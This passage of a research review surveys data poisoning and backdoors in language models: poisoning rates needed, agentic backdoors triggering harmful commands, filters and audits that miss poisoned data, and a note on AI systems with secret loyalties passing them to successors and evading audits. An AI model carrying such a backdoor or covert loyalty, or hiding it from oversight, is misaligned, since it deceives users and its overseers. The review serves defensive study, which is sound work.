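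| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | In up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Larger models leak more than clean ones under a handcrafted attack |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

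The fourth attack failed because the models had never properly learnt the behaviour, not because safety training removed it. Even before that training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. The trigger changed what they wrote, but often made it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues think that learning this behaviour may take more altered data or more capable models.

The bias towards a product or a false fact needs no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about the subject. It also has to compete with clean text about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues measured it only at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, so their results do not show whether a few hundred documents could produce it.

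Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of altered text only for the gibberish attack. The attack was as effective at 0.01 per cent as at the original share and still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, but not at 0.0001 per cent. Each model read 100 billion tokens, so the last two shares are a million and 100,000 altered tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts. Because Zhang and colleagues' models all read the same amount of text, their experiments could not show whether an attack needs a fixed number of altered documents or a fixed share, but the results are compatible with a fixed number.

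Souly and colleagues found their language-switching backdoors less durable. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the success rate declined slowly. They then imitated safety training with examples in which the user asks a question in German and the model replies in English. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models, 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, whereas general training in helpfulness does not, which may explain why the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived and this one did not.

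The 250-document study acknowledges that it leaves open whether such backdoors last through realistic later training, whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and whether the pattern holds for much larger models. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited more by getting documents into a training set than by how many they can write. Zhang and colleagues think attackers can overcome that obstacle. They start from an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia, and calculate that an attacker could alter up to 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection through Wikipedia alone.

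### From gibberish to harmful actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the first two of these questions by testing whether altered pretraining text can make a command-line agent run a harmful command. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 per cent were altered. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised training on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

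The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text had been altered. The rare trigger is a string that ordinary text never contains. The everyday trigger is a kind of text that occurs naturally on the victim's computer.

| Parameters | Rare trigger | Everyday trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
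| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The poisoned agents never produced the command in response to ordinary command-line requests, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability. The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the everyday trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last.

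The attack became much weaker with fewer documents. In a single run of the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20 per cent at an altered share of 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, it was 1.4 per cent, or about 14 of some 1,000 prompts. This small increase is probably noise, as Hu and colleagues say. Those 2,500 documents contained about half a million tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the models of Souly and colleagues. A harmful action that has to survive three stages of clean training is thus much harder to plant than gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

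Success also depended on the documents' content. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing them, with the same number of altered tokens. For the everyday trigger and the largest model, one gave the 92.7 per cent in the table and the other gave 3.2 per cent. So no single number of documents measures how vulnerable a model is, even for one behaviour.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

In 2024, the evidence on model size was mixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on altered data and found larger ones more susceptible, while Rando and Tramèr altered human preference data and found no clear connection with size. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, larger models were easier to poison into leaking prompts, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern.

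Later work has added more evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same text with the same altered documents, so the differences in the table come from size alone. The success rate rose with size for both triggers and both ways of writing the documents, with no sign of levelling off. However, their largest model has only 4 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the size of leading commercial models.

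In the 250-document study, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the altered documents by the extra clean text. The runs in which they changed only the amount of text suggest that this dilution is small, but those runs cover only models of up to 2 billion parameters and a fourfold range of text.

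Studies of preference data, including those from 2024, usually reported the share of examples altered, not the number. Neither measure reflects which examples the attacker picks, which made a large difference in the study of DPO described earlier. A share can also mislead about the size of an attack, because it depends on which examples are counted in the total. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), altering 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse was enough for a success rate above 90 per cent. That was 90 of 4,500 examples, or about 0.4 per cent of the whole fine-tuning set of 24,500.

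### Why a small share can be enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical account of backdoors that use a very small share of poisoned training data. In its model, the learner separates two classes of points, each spread around its centre in a bell shape. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a hidden direction, and gives them the other label. α represents the trigger's strength.

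A linear classifier trained on these data tilts towards the hidden direction by an amount of order πα. The trigger moves a test point α further in that direction, which changes its score by about πα². To keep the attack equally successful as the fraction π of altered examples shrinks, the trigger strength α has to grow like π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the altered examples needs a trigger ten times as strong.

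Neural networks can also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a single unit that is aligned with the trigger and squares its input. The trigger's effect on the score is then of order πα⁴, so the trigger strength α only has to grow like π^(−1/4) as the share π of altered examples shrinks. With a hundredth of the altered examples, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments with small networks trained on images confirmed that learning features lowers the trigger strength an attack requires at every share.

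Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the finding of a near-constant number, but it does not reproduce that finding. Under their formula, a fixed number of altered examples still needs a stronger trigger as the training set grows. The strength would have to rise by a factor of about 2.2 from 12 to 260 billion tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

### A solvable theory of overall damage

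Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study the damage that altered pretraining data does to a model's general quality, measured by the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They do not consider backdoors. In models they pretrained themselves, the damage grew approximately as ε^a, where ε is the altered share of the data. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

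This is surprising because the simplest theory gives an exponent of 2. If the loss is smooth, a small altered share ε moves the parameters in proportion to ε. Near its lowest point, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance moved, so the damage is proportional to ε², and halving the altered share would cut it to a quarter.

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a regression with P unknown coefficients and D training examples. Each example carries information about one randomly chosen coefficient. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so rare large examples carry much of the information. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. Lowering the cap limits the damage from altered examples but discards information from large clean ones. The best cap depends on the number of examples per coefficient.

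If D/P stays fixed, each coefficient has only a few clean examples, which cannot outweigh an altered one. An altered example therefore shifts the coefficient it lands on by an amount of order τ and causes a squared error of order τ². The share of coefficients hit is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, the total damage is

τ^(−q) + ετ²,

where the first term is the cost of the cap on clean data. The sum is smallest when τ is of order ε^(−1/(q + 2)), which makes the damage of order ε^(q/(q + 2)).

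If the number of examples per coefficient grows without limit, every coefficient has many clean and many altered examples, mixed in the same proportion. The altered ones shift each coefficient by only ετ, and the damage is

(τ^(−(q − 1)) + ετ)².

The best cap is now of order ε^(−1/q), and the damage is of order ε^(2 − 2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when data are scarce and 1 when they are ample, so cutting the altered share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 with scarce data and 100 with ample data. The learner is more sensitive to small amounts of poison with scarce data when q is above about 1.24, and with ample data when q is below that value. Simulations matched both exponents.

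The results for one coefficient suggest when an attacker needs a fixed number of altered examples and when the attacker needs a fixed share of the training set. Suppose a coefficient is estimated as a plain average of m clean examples and j altered ones, so the altered examples have a weight of j/(m + j). If m is 3, a single altered example has a weight of one quarter, however much data there is about other coefficients. If m grows in proportion to the whole training set, j has to grow at the same rate to keep the same weight. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles a coefficient with m = 0, where the total amount of data is irrelevant. An attacker spreading a false claim about a much-discussed subject would need a share of the training set, because that case resembles a coefficient with a large m.

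This is only an analogy. In the model of Halder and colleagues, altered examples fall on coefficients at random, whereas a backdoor attacker aims all of them at the same association. The theory also gives no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time could act as the cap in real language models, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still has to be established.

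### Comparison with the general theorems

The measured numbers of altered documents are far below the budgets in the general theorem on deterministic learners, which are of order √n. If clean documents were as long as the altered ones, the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues would contain about 155 million documents. For a set of that size, the theorem's formula gives a budget of about 38,000 altered documents to raise the probability of an event from 1 to 99 per cent. For the smallest training set, it gives about 5,700. Souly and colleagues needed at most 250 in both cases.

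The two results are consistent, because the theorem's budget is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. The theorem also covers a different kind of attack, which amplifies failures that already happen on some clean training sets. A model trained on clean text would practically never learn to write gibberish after one particular string, so there is no failure to amplify. The attacker instead adds documents that clean data would not contain, and no clean document contradicts them.

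The lower bound for chosen-target attacks, which relies on rare kinds of input, is closer to what happens here. A rare trigger is the extreme case, because the clean data contain no examples of it.

A guarantee on a model's average error also doesn't rule out these backdoors. Inputs with the trigger are so rare in the clean distribution that a model can fail on all of them without visibly changing its average. When Souly and colleagues tested one poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

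Certificates do cover such inputs, but the owner would have to pretrain more than 500 separate models to certify even a unanimous prediction against 250 added documents by partition voting.

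## Can altered training data be found and its effects removed?

Crude poisoning is fairly easy to find. But in recent tests on language models, filters missed almost all poisoned examples that looked like ordinary answers, and audits of the trained models did not reliably expose backdoors.

Voting certificates limit the damage from altered examples without identifying them. An owner who wants to find these examples or undo their effects can act at three stages, and the defense at each stage depends on an assumption about what the attacker cannot do.

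| Stage | What the owner does | What the attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Records where each example came from and every later change | Poison a trusted source or forge the records |
| Before training | Removes or rewrites suspicious examples | Make poisoned examples resemble clean ones |
| After training | Tests the model and retrains it to remove unwanted behaviour | Hide the behaviour from the tests or swap the model afterwards |

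### Tracking where data came from

A dataset's provenance is a record of where its data came from and who has changed it. The record can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. If someone breaks into the owner's storage and edits a document, its hash will no longer match the one on record. If the owner later learns that a supplier was corrupt, they can use the record to find that supplier's examples and delete them before retraining.

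Official guidance recommends measures of this kind. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four countries, sets out ten steps for handling data securely. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the first steps are to use reliable sources and verify the data's integrity. The guidance covers risks from data suppliers, deliberate poisoning and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system encounters.

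A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the owner recorded the hash, but not that the file was clean at the time. If an attacker edits a web page before the owner collects it, the page still passes the check, and about 250 such pages can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model.

### Removing outliers

Research on filtering began with much smaller models. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied filters that delete outliers before training. One such filter removes examples that are too far from the centre of their class. Suppose that messages labelled "spam" contain 12 links on average and that the filter allows a difference of up to 8. It would delete a message labelled "spam" that has no links, but keep one with 5.

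Such a filter can limit the harm from poisoned examples even if it does not catch them all. Suppose an attacker adds k examples that pass the filter to n clean ones, and the learner picks the model with the lowest total loss on the combined set. Take any other model θ for comparison. The trained model's total loss is at most θ's. On each added example, θ's loss is at most the highest loss it has on anything the filter would let through. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no more than its total loss. Dividing by n gives

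average clean loss ≤ θ's average clean loss + (k/n) · θ's highest loss on any permitted example.

This bound holds for every θ, so the owner can search for the θ that makes it lowest. For example, suppose θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1.5 on any permitted example. If the attacker adds examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean set, the trained model's average clean loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. Under the loss that Steinhardt and colleagues used, every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 9.5 per cent of the clean training examples.

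Extending the bound to new data requires assuming that the training set is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that deleting outliers from the clean data has little effect on the model. The bound is therefore approximate. It limits the model's overall loss but does not guarantee any single prediction.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that used the true class centres, and the results differed greatly between data sets. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7 per cent even when the attacker added 30 per cent poisoned data. On film reviews, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. In practice, the data's owner has to compute the centres from data that may already be poisoned. When the filter used centres computed this way, adding 30 per cent poisoned data raised the error on the digits to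 40 per cent.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) tested five common filters against attacks designed to evade them. By adding 3 per cent poisoned data, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and that of the film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, all failed against the same defences. A filter that stops every known attack may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied it.

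Their attacker knew the clean training set, the test set and the training method, and the classifiers were linear. They also studied only automatic filters, so a person reading the poisoned examples might still have noticed something odd.

### Filters for language models

In early tests on language models, reported in *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues found that filters could pick out anomalous examples, but success varied with the attack, the filter and the subject the attacker wanted to promote. It was also hard to catch most of the poisoned examples without discarding many clean ones.

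In *Phantom Transfer*, a later study from the same group, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters under conditions that favoured the defender. They fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4.1, on short answers to everyday prompts. The answers appeared to train the models only to be brief, but they also made the models favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To measure this, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or place and counted how often it named the planted subject.

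The researchers tested eleven defences on the data. In some tests, the defender knew how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, which a real owner would not know. Two kinds of filter, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a reviewer, had caught every example of an older backdoor. On this data, the filters flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, even with full knowledge of the attack. Without that knowledge, they flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean data, so they barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones.

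The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the planted subject after three treatments of the training data. The first treatment, removing a random tenth of the data, is for comparison. Models trained on clean data almost never named these subjects.

| Subject | Random tenth removed | Informed reviewer's picks removed | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
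| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions per figure, differences of a few points could be chance. Some of the reductions that Draganov and colleagues call marginal are large. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewording the answers cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent. A classifier trained on genuine poisoned examples removed that model's preference for Stalin, but left its preferences for the other three subjects at 34 to 56 per cent. Some defences weakened the attack, but none stopped it for all four subjects.

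The attack in Draganov, Dur and colleagues' post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026) also needs a large share of the training data. Most of the data sets were entirely poisoned. With clean examples mixed in, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered, not their number. A reader commenting on the post attributed the difference from the 250-document study to this attack having no rare trigger, since clean answers can counteract a general preference. An outsider who can plant only a few hundred documents is therefore unlikely to succeed with this attack, but a company that supplies a whole fine-tuning set might.

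### Objections to the study

An earlier post by the group, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, had drawn the objection that the data still contained hints of the planted subject, which a better reviewer might notice. One commenter tested this informally by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the attack and 1,000 examples from each of five data sets. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. The group had run a similar test, telling a Claude model only that the data might be poisoned. That model identified one of the three subjects that Opus 4.5 found or came close to.

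*Phantom Transfer* partly answers the objection, because the preference remained after Draganov and colleagues removed everything that an informed reviewer flagged. But that reviewer was a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, and a stronger one might flag more. The researchers also did not formally test whether people could spot a pattern in the data.

Another commenter objected to the word "subliminal", which refers to a model passing a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. That effect mostly disappears when a different model produced the data, so a monitor built on a different model might not detect it. *Phantom Transfer* works across model families, which suggests that the signal lies in associations that different models share. The commenter therefore thought a good monitor was more feasible here, but became less optimistic about simple monitors after seeing the informal test. Draganov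 and colleagues have not identified the signal.

### Testing and repairing the model

Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. They asked the models directly about their preferences and used a second language model to judge whether something was wrong. It judged that something was wrong in every test of a model with a planted preference, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another at length, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

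Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger may never use it, in which case the model behaves normally throughout the test.

If the model's owner knows which examples are poisoned, the surest repair is to delete them and retrain. Otherwise, the owner can try to remove the planted behaviour with further training. Souly and colleagues found that examples that directly oppose the behaviour can weaken it. The owner can write such examples only if they know what the attacker planted.

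One way to check a model for poisoning is trigger inversion, which uses access to the model's internals to search for inputs that set off the unwanted behaviour. Could an attacker plant a trigger that no such search could recover?

### Why poisoning cannot hide a trigger cryptographically

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot make backdoor triggers work like digital signatures if information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid digital signatures, however many of them other people have seen. If triggers had this property, an attacker could keep producing new ones, and blocking the known ones would not help.

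In the proof, planting a backdoor is a form of learning. The attacker's examples pair triggers with the planted response and other inputs with normal responses. The attack works on new triggers only if the trained model can tell the two kinds of input apart. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and learn the rule that separates them just as accurately. Suppose the backdoored model misses 5 per cent of triggers and wrongly gives the planted response to 1 per cent of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on 3 per cent of inputs. It also follows that if no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, training on poisoned examples cannot plant it.

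Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker kept secret part of the rule that decided which lists were triggers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. Under the hard rule, both scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

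The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers with correct labels. An owner who only suspects a backdoor has no such examples, so the result does not yet provide a practical detector. Kaneko tried to address this with trigger inversion on backdoors that respond only when several strings appear together. For one or two strings, inversion worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed. The search also used the planted response, so the defender had to know what behaviour to look for.

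The proof also assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and all its inputs, and knows the training procedure except for the trigger rule. Recovering that rule is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists or removing it. An owner who knows the planted response can test any input by running the model on it, so the harder problem is finding inputs worth testing.

The theorem does not cover attackers who do more than label examples. Kaneko notes that earlier researchers built cryptographically hidden backdoors by tampering with the random bits used in training or by writing directly to the model's weights. An insider might be able to do either. The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor. The backdoors in *Phantom Transfer* do not meet this condition, because the researchers removed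 mentions of the trigger subject from the training data.

### Combining data records with audits

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that companies should combine audits with tamper-proof records of all training data. It focuses mainly on secret loyalties, where an AI system covertly serves one person or group. The attacker could be a foreign state, an employee or another AI system. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a system with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

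The note compares three levels of protection.

| Plan | Prevents swapping of the deployed model | Audits the model | Keeps tamper-proof data records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

The records in Plan A are meant to stop an attacker from adding unchecked data. The company can filter the recorded data before training and later use it to decide what an audit should look for. However, poisoned data can enter through an approved route if it looks harmless, as in *Phantom Transfer*. Forethought suggests treating data created partway through training with extra caution and keeping details of the filters secret, so that insiders cannot practise evading them. Steinhardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, since a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

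Under Plan B, an attacker can insert unrecorded data, so the company depends on audits to detect its effects. In January 2026, Forethought believed that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that this might change as models become better at hiding secrets. A loyalty triggered only by a password is harder to find. One proposal, which Forethought lists as a research question rather than a tested method, is to train several known passwords into the model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

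Forethought expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run. It would still give Plan B about 55 per cent of additional research effort and Plan A 40 per cent, because companies may not have complete records in place if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

Under Plan C, an attacker can still take the simpler route of replacing the audited model with a disloyal one, without poisoning any data. Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies were in this position when it published the note.
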